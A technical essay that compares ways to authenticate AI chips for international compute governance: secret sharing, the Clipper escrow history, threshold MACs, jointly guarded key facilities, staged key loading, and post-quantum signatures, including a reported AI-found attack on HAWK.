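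Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a key so that a chosen number of holders can rebuild it. To let any two of three governments rebuild the key, a dealer picks a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value, then gives each government a different point on the line. Any two governments can combine their points to work out the line, and therefore the key.

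For example, let the secret be 7 and the line f(x) = 7 + 3x, with arithmetic modulo 11, so that numbers wrap around after 10. The shares are f(1) = 10, f(2) = 2 and f(3) = 5. The first two governments can compute

2 × 10 − 2 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11.

The first government alone learns nothing, because for each of the 11 possible secrets, exactly one line fits both that secret and the government's point. For larger groups, the dealer uses a curve that takes k points to determine. *Composable Security of Distributed Symmetric Key Establishment Protocol* (2023) states the general rule that k − 1 shares are independent of the secret. A quantum computer therefore can't help someone with too few shares.

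The holders can also replace their shares without changing the secret, by adding points from a random line that passes through zero. With the line 4x, the new shares in the example are 3, 10 and 6, which still give 7. *Distributed Pseudo-random Functions and KDCs* (Naor, Pinkas and Reingold, 1999) suggests refreshing shares this way as often as once a day. Old shares don't combine with new ones, so hackers would then have to break into enough of the holders' systems within one day, whereas the hackers in SK Telecom's network had years. Chips with fused keys can keep working because the key stays the same.

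To use a key split by secret sharing, the governments have to rebuild it, and whoever operates the machine that does this could keep a copy. If they split a master key, checking one chip puts the keys of all five million chips at risk. They could split each device key separately and rebuild only the one they need, but daily checks of the whole fleet would expose every key on the first day. Secret sharing is better suited to a backup key that the governments don't expect to use.

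### The Clipper chip's two agencies

The US government split keys between two agencies in the 1990s. Its Clipper chip encrypted phone calls but let investigators decrypt them with legal authorisation. Each chip had an 80-bit key U, the XOR of two halves, and each agency kept one half. Denning (1993), in *The Clipper Chip*, describes the planned procedure for making the keys:

1. An agent from each agency enters a vault and types a secret number into a laptop.
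2. The laptop uses the two numbers and a chip's serial number to compute the halves U₁ and U₂, and then U = U₁ ⊕ U₂.
3. It writes each agency's halves to a separate floppy disk and the complete keys to a third disk.
4. Equipment in the vault programs about 300 chips from the third disk.
5. The agents leave with their disks, and nothing else that was written during the session is kept.

One laptop thus computed every complete key before the keys were split. Denning adds that the agents might destroy the laptop as a precaution. That could reassure two agencies of the same government, but a rival government would worry that the laptop had already sent the keys somewhere. The procedure was also slow. At 300 chips per session, five million AI chips would take almost 17,000 sessions.

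The halves of a key were joined again when investigators used it. According to Denning and Smid, in *Key Escrowing Today*, officers from both agencies brought their halves to a special processor, which rebuilt the key. Investigators had to erase it by the end of the authorised surveillance and confirm to both agencies that they had done so. Both agencies, NIST and the Treasury, answered to the president, and Smid, who managed the programme, worked at NIST. Rival governments would be more independent of each other, but they would have the same problem with the laptop and the processor.

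Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility warned in its *Call for Clipper Comments* (1993) that foreigners were unlikely to buy security products if the US government held the keys. The Clipper chip project was defunct by 1996, according to Crypto Museum's *Clipper Chip*. Foreign buyers of NVIDIA's chips could raise the same objection if only the US government held the keys.

### Computing a tag in pieces

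Naor and colleagues describe how several parties can compute a secret function together without rebuilding its key. One of their methods works with any MAC that behaves like a random function, including HMAC. For three governments, the tag on a message x is

T = F(k₁₂, x) ⊕ F(k₁₃, x) ⊕ F(k₂₃, x),

where F is HMAC. The chip contains all three keys and computes T by itself. Each government holds the two keys that carry its number:

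- The United States, government 1, holds k₁₂ and k₁₃.
- China, government 2, holds k₁₂ and k₂₃.
- Switzerland, government 3, holds k₁₃ and k₂₃.

Each government lacks one of the three keys, but any two governments together have all three. Suppose the pieces computed with these keys are four bits long: 0110, 1011 and 0001. The tag is their XOR, 1100. The United States can compute the first two pieces, whose XOR is 1101, but without the third, all 16 possible tags are equally likely. Real pieces are 256 bits long, which makes guessing the tag infeasible.

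To check a chip, the governments exchange pieces instead of keys:

1. A server sends the chip a fresh nonce, times the reply and publishes the chip's report and T.
2. Each government computes its pieces and publishes a hash of each one.
3. The governments reveal the pieces and check them against the hashes.
4. They XOR one copy of each piece and compare the result with T.

The governments must not reveal their pieces before T is public, because anyone could then assemble the tag and give it to a decoy. The hashes in step 2 prevent a government from choosing its piece after seeing the others', which would let it make a false tag appear correct.

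A dishonest government could also supply a false piece to make an honest chip fail. In *A Simple Method for Generating and Sharing Pseudo-Random Functions*, Micali and Sidney (1995) proposed a similar scheme for chips like Clipper and suggested trying every combination of the pieces the parties supply. Here each piece has two holders, so there are at most eight combinations. If all three governments take part and only one lies, one combination contains only true pieces. If a combination matches T, the chip's answer was correct, and a holder who supplied a different piece lied or made a mistake. If only two governments take part and the pieces don't match T, they can't tell whether the chip or one of them is at fault.

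### How quickly the keys multiply

If computing the tag must take at least three of five governments, every pair of governments must lack at least one key. There are ten pairs, so the scheme needs ten keys, each withheld from one pair and held by the other three governments. Each government therefore holds six keys. In general, requiring k of n governments to cooperate takes C(n, k − 1) keys, the number of ways to choose k − 1 governments from n.

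| Governments needed | Keys in each chip | Keys each government holds | Fuses per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 3 | 2 | 768 |
| 3 of 5 | 10 | 6 | 2,560 |
| 4 of 7 | 35 | 20 | 8,960 |
| 5 of 9 | 126 | 70 | 32,256 |

Naor and colleagues give an example with 50 servers and a threshold of four, which needs 19,600 keys. They also don't know how to refresh the keys in this scheme the way Shamir's shares can be refreshed. Neither problem is serious for a treaty with three or five key holders. Each chip's keys can be derived from master keys as before, so each of five governments would store only six master keys, or 192 bytes.

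Speed isn't a problem either. The joint encryption system in *DiSE* (Agrawal, Mohassel and colleagues, 2018) is built on these functions and handled up to a million operations per second. A version that withstands cheating participants manages at most a few hundred, according to *HiSE* (Dey, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025). Checking five million chips daily would require about 58 checks per second, which even the slower version could handle.

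Another scheme from Naor and colleagues avoids the growth in keys. Each party stores one number and can prove that its piece is correct, but the security depends on discrete logarithms, which Shor's algorithm can compute on a quantum computer. *EQuADiSE* (Sinha, Patranabis and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) instead uses a lattice problem for which nobody knows an efficient quantum attack. Its scheme also withstands an attacker who chooses which parties to corrupt while the system is running.

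A chip could also keep a single ordinary HMAC key while the governments hold shares of it and compute the tag jointly. NIST is collecting such methods. Brandão and Peralta include HMAC in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (2026) but point out that standard secret-key algorithms are often inefficient to divide. They also warn that publishing an elliptic-curve commitment to a shared AES key would make the key vulnerable to quantum computers. Only two of NIST's 60 preliminary entries include standard MACs. With so few governments involved, storing a few extra keys in each chip is simpler.

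Joint tags and separate keys both take 768 fuses for three governments, but separate keys look better for attestation and location checks. With joint tags, China would have to worry that the United States might persuade Switzerland to help it forge evidence. Requiring all three governments to cooperate would prevent this, but then any one of them could block every check. Joint tags are more useful inside a single government. If the United States divided its own keys between two agencies this way, a hacker would have to break into both.

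### A jointly guarded facility

The governments could also put the only copy of the keys in one building, inside hardware security modules that check tags without releasing the keys. Guards from every country would watch the doors. Each government would also load a separate key of its own into the modules, which would use that key to authenticate the results sent to that government. Someone who controlled only the network could not change a result without being detected.

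The internet has used a similar arrangement since 2010. DNSSEC, the system that signs the internet's directory of addresses so that nobody can redirect users with false entries, relies on a single root key. ICANN, an American non-profit, keeps this key in security modules at two sites, in Virginia and California. About four times a year, it uses the key in a ceremony streamed online. Each site has seven volunteers from different countries who hold keys to boxes of smart cards, and three must attend to activate a module. Seven other people hold shares that protect the backup, and five are needed to restore it.

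These ceremonies show that people from many countries can jointly supervise a key for years. But both sites are in the United States, where the authorities could seize the buildings or keep the volunteers out. The volunteers' cards unlock the module but contain no part of the root key, so they offer no protection if the module has a hidden flaw. Rival governments would want a neutral host, and could put one module from each country in the building and require the modules to agree. However, each added module would give its maker a chance to steal the keys.

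Public keys also make the ceremonies easier to trust because anyone can check the root key's signatures. A false signature could serve as evidence that someone had misused the key, whereas a forged MAC tag would give an outsider no such evidence.

Infrequent ceremonies also don't suit daily checks. In February 2020, ICANN postponed a ceremony because a safe wouldn't open. Two months later, during the pandemic, it signed nine months' worth of material at once. A chip facility could likewise use a ceremony to release several months' worth of temporary keys to online servers, but whoever controlled those servers could forge answers until the keys expired.

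### Loading keys in a country that others distrust

All four arrangements fail if someone copies the keys while they are being loaded into the chip. Loading is the hardest step to divide among governments, because the country that makes the chip may see every key. China would have particular reason to worry about American-designed chips made in Taiwan.

VLSI Technology made blank Clipper chips and another company, Mykotronx, programmed them with keys, so the factory never needed the keys. Micali and Sidney go further and have each key holder give its keys directly to the chip, which combines them internally, so no outside computer ever has the complete set. If two holders of the same key supply different values, the chip reports an error.

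For joint tags among three governments, this could work in stages:

1. The factory ships chips with blank key memory to a site in Switzerland.
2. The United States connects its own equipment and loads k₁₂ and k₁₃.
3. China loads k₂₃ and its copy of k₁₂, which the chip compares with the first copy.
4. Switzerland supplies its copies of k₁₃ and k₂₃, and the chip compares these too.
5. The chip locks the key memory, and only then starts to answer nonces.

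The chip should not compute tags with any key until the last step. Otherwise China could measure the chip's power consumption during step 3 and try to recover k₁₃, which China isn't supposed to have. Loading the keys at a neutral site is more plausible than sending every chip through each country in turn, given the US export controls on China. At one second per chip, one loading station would take 58 days to load one government's keys into five million chips.

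The chip could also generate the keys itself and encrypt each one with ML-KEM under the public key of the government that should receive it. Factory equipment would then handle only encrypted keys. Each government should test the chip after it leaves the factory, in case someone replaced the encrypted key with one they knew. Governments must also trust the chip's random number generator, because the chip's designer could rig it to produce numbers that look random but that the designer can predict. *Trustless Distributed Symmetric-key Encryption* (2024) describes how key holders can generate shared keys together so that no single dealer has to know them, but the keys would still have to get into the chip.

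Staged loading doesn't protect against a rigged chip either, because a hidden circuit could send out the keys after every government had loaded them. Petrie proposes taking a random sample of chips apart and imaging their circuits. If a fraction p of the chips are rigged and inspectors always recognise a rigged chip, a sample of m chips includes at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If 1% of chips are rigged, sampling 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. At $37,000 per chip, that costs $11 million. But a country that wanted to hide 1,000 GPUs would need to rig only those 1,000 out of five million, and a sample of 300 would have only a 6% chance of finding one. A 95% chance would take about 15,000 chips, worth $555 million. Sampling bare chips before the expensive packaging would cost less but would miss anything added later.

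The formula also assumes that inspectors can find a small malicious circuit among 80 billion transistors. Inspectors could not tell from any sample of chips whether the loading equipment had copied the keys, because copying leaves no mark on the chip. Governments that used staged loading would therefore have to inspect each other's equipment as well.

### Shared control over what chips may do

Proposals for multilateral chip controls mostly concern permission to use chips. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small processor that can enforce rules on the chip. The processor would accept new firmware only if k of n authorised parties had signed it. It could also stop the AI chip if updates did not arrive at regular intervals, such as every three months. A 2025 report by Petrie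 and colleagues adds that certain activities, such as large new training runs, could require approval from several states. Petrie also recommends requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the keys that authorise licences.

These proposals use signatures, but a joint tag made with shared keys could serve the same purpose. The chip would send a nonce, two governments would each supply a piece of the tag, and the combined tag would be the licence. Joint tags suit licences better than evidence because only the chip has to check a licence, and it already contains all the keys.

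The threshold determines who can switch chips off. With a 2-of-3 rule, two governments can license chips over the third's objections, and any two can shut down the whole fleet by refusing to license it. If all three must agree, each has a veto, and a diplomatic dispute could stop every data centre that depends on the licences. Petrie and colleagues suggest a fallback for firmware updates that would also limit this danger. A chip could always return to a permanently approved set of minimal rules, for instance one that only limits how many chips can work together, so no government could use its veto to restrict the chip further.

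## Comparison with post-quantum signatures

Rival governments wouldn't need to divide a key store if chips signed their reports with a post-quantum signature scheme, because each would hold only public keys. NIST has approved several such schemes. The main ones are ML-DSA, whose security depends on a lattice problem being hard to solve (lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions), and LMS and SLH-DSA, whose security depends only on hash functions.

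### How the signatures work

ML-DSA hides its private key in a set of linear equations with small errors. The public key contains a table A and the result

t = As₁ + s₂,

where s₁ and s₂ are secret lists of small values. Without s₂, anyone could solve for s₁ with ordinary algebra. With it, finding s₁ is the Module Learning With Errors problem, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm, quantum or otherwise. To sign, the chip picks a random list y of small values, hashes the message with a rounded copy of Ay to get a value c, and sends c and z = y + cs₁. The verifier computes Az − ct, which equals Ay − cs₂. This is so close to Ay that, with a short hint from the signer, it rounds to the same result, and the verifier can repeat the hash and compare it with c. Since z could gradually reveal s₁, the chip discards any z that falls outside a set range and tries again. According to NIST's *Module-Lattice-Based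 Digital Signature Standard* (2024), the middle version, ML-DSA-65, needs about five attempts on average. Its security also depends on a less common lattice assumption called SelfTargetMSIS.

LMS builds signatures from chains of hashes. The signer takes a secret random value, hashes it 255 times in a row and publishes the last result. To sign the number 100, it reveals the value after 100 hashes, and the verifier hashes that 155 more times to reach the public value. Signing a 32-byte message hash takes 32 chains, plus two for a checksum that stops attackers from turning a signed number into a larger one. Each set of 34 chains can safely sign only once, so the signer prepares thousands of sets and hashes their public values together into a single public key. An attacker would have to run the hash function backwards to forge a signature, unless the signer used the same set twice.

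With SLH-DSA, the chip doesn't need to count the keys it has used. Its key pair contains at least 2^63 small keys, all generated from one secret seed, and each can safely sign a few messages. A hash of the message determines which small key the chip uses, so the chip is extremely unlikely to use any one key too often. Layers of one-time keys like those in LMS link each small key to the public key. NIST's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* (2024) bases the scheme's security on the difficulty of finding an input that produces a given hash, and on several related properties of hash functions.

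### What each scheme costs

The table compares HMAC with versions of the three signature schemes. The LMS version can sign 32,768 times, enough for 17 years of checks at five a day.

| Scheme | Tag or signature | Public key | Secret in the chip | Work per answer | Secrets held by the verifier | Non-repudiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMAC-SHA-256 | 32 bytes | None | 32 bytes | At least 4 hash steps | Device keys or a master key | No |
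| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 1,952 bytes | 32 bytes | 85 microseconds on a desktop processor | None | Yes |
| LMS | 1,612 bytes | 56 bytes | 32 bytes, plus a counter | About 4,000 hash steps | None | Yes |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 32 bytes | 32 bytes | 2.2 million hash calls | None | Yes |

Żarski and colleagues measured the ML-DSA time. The SLH-DSA count comes from NIST, which gives a signing time of about 0.2 seconds for SLH-DSA on an older desktop processor. LMS also needs about 284 million hash steps once to create its keys. The chip can avoid repeating most of that work if it has about 2 MB of ordinary storage.

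These differences matter for a battery-powered sensor but hardly at all for an AI chip. If five million chips each sent one SLH-DSA signature a day, they would send 39 GB a day in total, an average of 3.6 megabits per second. The hash-based schemes can use the same SHA-256 circuit as HMAC. ML-DSA needs additional circuits, but even a million logic gates would be only about 0.005% of an H100.

Location checks can leave slow signing out of the timing measurement, which matters because a signal can travel 40,000 kilometres through optical fibre in 0.2 seconds. The chip answers the nonce immediately with a fresh random number, then signs the nonce and the number together. The verifier times only the first reply. A decoy near the server would have to guess the number, and the signature would expose a wrong guess. This works as long as the owner can't predict or control the chip's random numbers.

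NIST is also preparing smaller SLH-DSA signatures. Its draft *Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets for Limited Signature Use Cases* (Moody and Dang, 2026) adds six versions that allow at most 2^24 signatures per key. That is enough for a manufacturer signing firmware, but a chip's owner could exceed the limit within months, so the chip would have to enforce it.

LMS is also better suited to manufacturers than to chips. A manufacturer can keep the counter in a hardware security module, but a GPU's owner might interfere with the chip's counter to make the chip reuse a set of chains. Żarski and colleagues note that the NSA requires LMS or a similar scheme for firmware in national security systems.

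### HAWK and the risk of new mathematics

The best argument for MACs is that someone may find a flaw in the newer mathematics behind post-quantum signatures. In July 2026, for example, an attack roughly halved the key strength of HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that had passed two rounds of NIST's competition for additional signatures. Its designers, who included researchers at Leiden University and the Dutch mathematics institute CWI (Leiden University, *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, 2026), withdrew it the next day.

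Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic, found the attack. HAWK's security depends on the difficulty of recognising a simple lattice in disguise. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible, but hadn't shown whether anyone could find one in HAWK. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that two copies of the model worked on the idea, and that one dismissed it as infeasible while the other made it work. The attack reduced the work of recovering a key for a small test version, HAWK-256, from 2^64 steps to 2^38. Developing it took 60 hours and about $100,000, and the researcher who supervised the model wasn't an expert in lattices.

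*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on the cryptographer Matthew Green's blog, points out that the attack used known tools. This suggests that other schemes may have flaws that nobody has looked for hard enough. The post argues that public-key schemes are more exposed because they need mathematical problems with a convenient structure, and few people have studied those problems closely. Designers can instead make secret-key ciphers "very messy and hard to untangle."

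Mythos's work on AES fits this pattern. It sped up the best attack on a weakened version, with 7 of the 10 rounds, by a factor of 200 to 800. But the attack still needs 2^105 chosen encryptions, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion per second. The model did much better against LEA, a secret-key cipher for low-power devices. It recovered keys from a version with 13 of the 24 rounds in under an hour, whereas the best earlier attack needed about 2^86 steps. A cipher is therefore not safe just because it uses a secret key, although the full versions of both ciphers remain unbroken.

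HAWK's failure is only indirect evidence against ML-DSA. The attack on HAWK doesn't work on ML-DSA, which cryptographers have studied publicly since 2017. HAWK's designers could have restored its strength by doubling its keys, but that would have removed most of its advantage over its competitors. A chip's signing circuit is harder to enlarge after manufacture, so it makes sense to start with a wide security margin. NIST rates the largest version, ML-DSA-87, as comparable in strength to AES-256. If an attack halved its strength in bits, the chip would still have roughly the protection of AES-128. ML-DSA-87 signatures are only 1,318 bytes longer than those of ML-DSA-65.

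### Why hash-based signatures weaken the case for MACs

A regulator that distrusts lattice-based signatures such as ML-DSA can use SLH-DSA instead of a shared key. Ericsson's *Comments on SP 800-230 IPD (Additional SLH-DSA Parameter Sets)* (2026) says SLH-DSA's main advantage over ML-DSA is that it relies only on the strength of a hash function. Some European agencies require ML-DSA to be used with an older signature scheme during the transition, but Ericsson says that no government requires this for SLH-DSA.

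HMAC makes somewhat weaker assumptions about SHA-256 than SLH-DSA does. Both need outputs that look random to anyone without the secret, but SLH-DSA also needs attackers to be unable to work backwards from public hashes. Still, a flaw that let someone forge SLH-DSA signatures would cast serious doubt on HMAC-SHA-256 as well. SLH-DSA therefore relies on a slightly stronger assumption about a well-studied function, but the regulator no longer has to protect a key store, and outsiders can check the evidence.

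MACs still have a practical advantage against a chip owner with laboratory equipment. HMAC's few hash steps are easier to shield than the millions in SLH-DSA. NIST warns that power measurements and deliberately caused errors can threaten hash-based signatures. For example, a voltage glitch at the right moment can make SLH-DSA use the same one-time key on two different values, which helps an attacker forge a signature. Having the chip check each signature before releasing it doesn't catch every such error. HMAC avoids this problem because it has no one-time keys.

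### Adoption in chips and standards

The standards that chips use to identify themselves have begun to include post-quantum signatures. SPDM 1.4, released in May 2025, was the first version of the SPDM protocol to support them. PQShield, which sells post-quantum technology, says in *Post-quantum security in platform management* that version 1.4 supports every strength of ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, as well as ML-KEM. The protocol doesn't require any of them, and the two devices choose from the algorithms they both support, so a regulator should refuse to continue if a chip offers only ECDSA.

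ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* made SPDM an international standard in February 2026. It keeps the shared-key mode, so manufacturers have standard messages for both signatures and MACs.

Caliptra, an open-source design from AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, provides the hardware that a chip needs to identify itself and check its firmware. Its second version added circuits for ML-DSA. OpenTitan, another open-source design, is already in production. Ericsson cites it as a system that moved to post-quantum signatures before NIST's smaller SLH-DSA versions were ready.

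NVIDIA's position is less clear. It helped start Caliptra, but the signing components in its GB200 switch trays use ECDSA. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, gave a talk in June on extending attestation to whole racks of its newer Vera Rubin hardware. Their summary covers inconsistent standards and attacks in which one device answers for another, but doesn't mention post-quantum signatures. The summary is short, so the hardware may still support them, and a regulator would need to ask NVIDIA.

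### Requiring both a signature and a MAC

A regulator could reduce its dependence on any one scheme by requiring both a signature and a MAC. The chip would sign its report and the regulator's nonce, then use its device key to compute a MAC over the report, nonce and signature. The regulator would accept the report only if both the signature and the MAC were correct. The table shows what an attacker would have to do under this design and three others.

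| Design | To fool the regulator | To fool an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA and HMAC, both required | Break ML-DSA and steal the device key | Break ML-DSA |
| ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, both required | Break both schemes | Break both schemes |
| ML-DSA or HMAC, either accepted | Break ML-DSA or steal the device key | Break ML-DSA |
| ML-DSA, with a dormant shared key | Break ML-DSA; after a switch to a new scheme, also steal the dormant key | Break ML-DSA, until outsiders stop accepting it |

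In all four designs, someone who extracts every key from a chip can forge that chip's reports. The table assumes that attackers can't install false firmware and have the chip authenticate their reports.

Requiring both proofs makes the key store a less attractive target, since a thief who copied all five million device keys still couldn't forge a report without breaking ML-DSA. The regulator can't forge a report alone either. But outsiders gain nothing from the MAC because they can't check it. Accepting either proof, perhaps to tolerate faults, would be a mistake because an attacker could forge whichever was easier.

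Two signatures also protect outsiders, and they don't require the regulator to hold any secrets. Ericsson advises against combining signatures in most cases. Where it is necessary, Ericsson recommends two independent signatures with separate certificate chains, so that a verifier can later drop one without changing the other. The root keys need this protection too, or an attacker could forge the chip's certificate instead.

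### A dormant key for recovery

A shared key could also stay unused until a signature scheme fails. The factory would put a 256-bit recovery key in each chip and send a copy to an offline vault. If someone broke ML-DSA, the regulator would re-register the chips as follows:

1. The manufacturer releases firmware that contains a new signature scheme. The chip checks the firmware with LMS, which the attack hasn't affected.
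2. The chip generates a new key pair and receives a nonce from the vault.
3. It uses the recovery key to compute a tag over the nonce, its ID and the new public key.
4. The vault checks the tag, and the regulator issues a certificate for the new public key.

Someone who could forge only ML-DSA signatures couldn't register a false key, because they would also need the recovery key or a way to install firmware that made the chip compute a tag for their own public key. The firmware signature therefore has to use a scheme other than ML-DSA. The chip also needs a processor and enough memory to run a signature scheme its designers didn't anticipate.

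The recovery key offers no protection until someone uses it. An attacker with a secret attack on ML-DSA could impersonate a chip for as long as others trusted its public key. IETF's *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026) describes the same risk for quantum attacks on older signatures. The regulator could use the recovery keys once a year to look for impostors, but the vault would then have to work with the keys more often. Requiring a MAC with every report would stop the impostor immediately, but it would keep a key store in daily use.

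A specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops data-centre hardware, describes a more limited kind of recovery. A data-centre operator can issue its own certificate for a chip when it arrives and keep trusting it even if someone later steals the manufacturer's root key. A regulator could do the same when it registers a chip. But the new certificate covers a public key that the chip already has, so it doesn't help if the signature scheme itself fails.

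The recovery key could be an SLH-DSA key instead of a shared one. The factory would record a dormant public key for each chip, and the chip would use the matching private key to sign its new public key. For five million chips, the list of dormant public keys would take up 160 MB, the same as a list of shared keys, but anyone could hold a copy. A shared recovery key would add more protection if it used AES-CMAC, since a flaw in SHA-256 could affect both SLH-DSA and HMAC but wouldn't necessarily affect AES. The firmware check would then also need a signature that doesn't depend on SHA-256.
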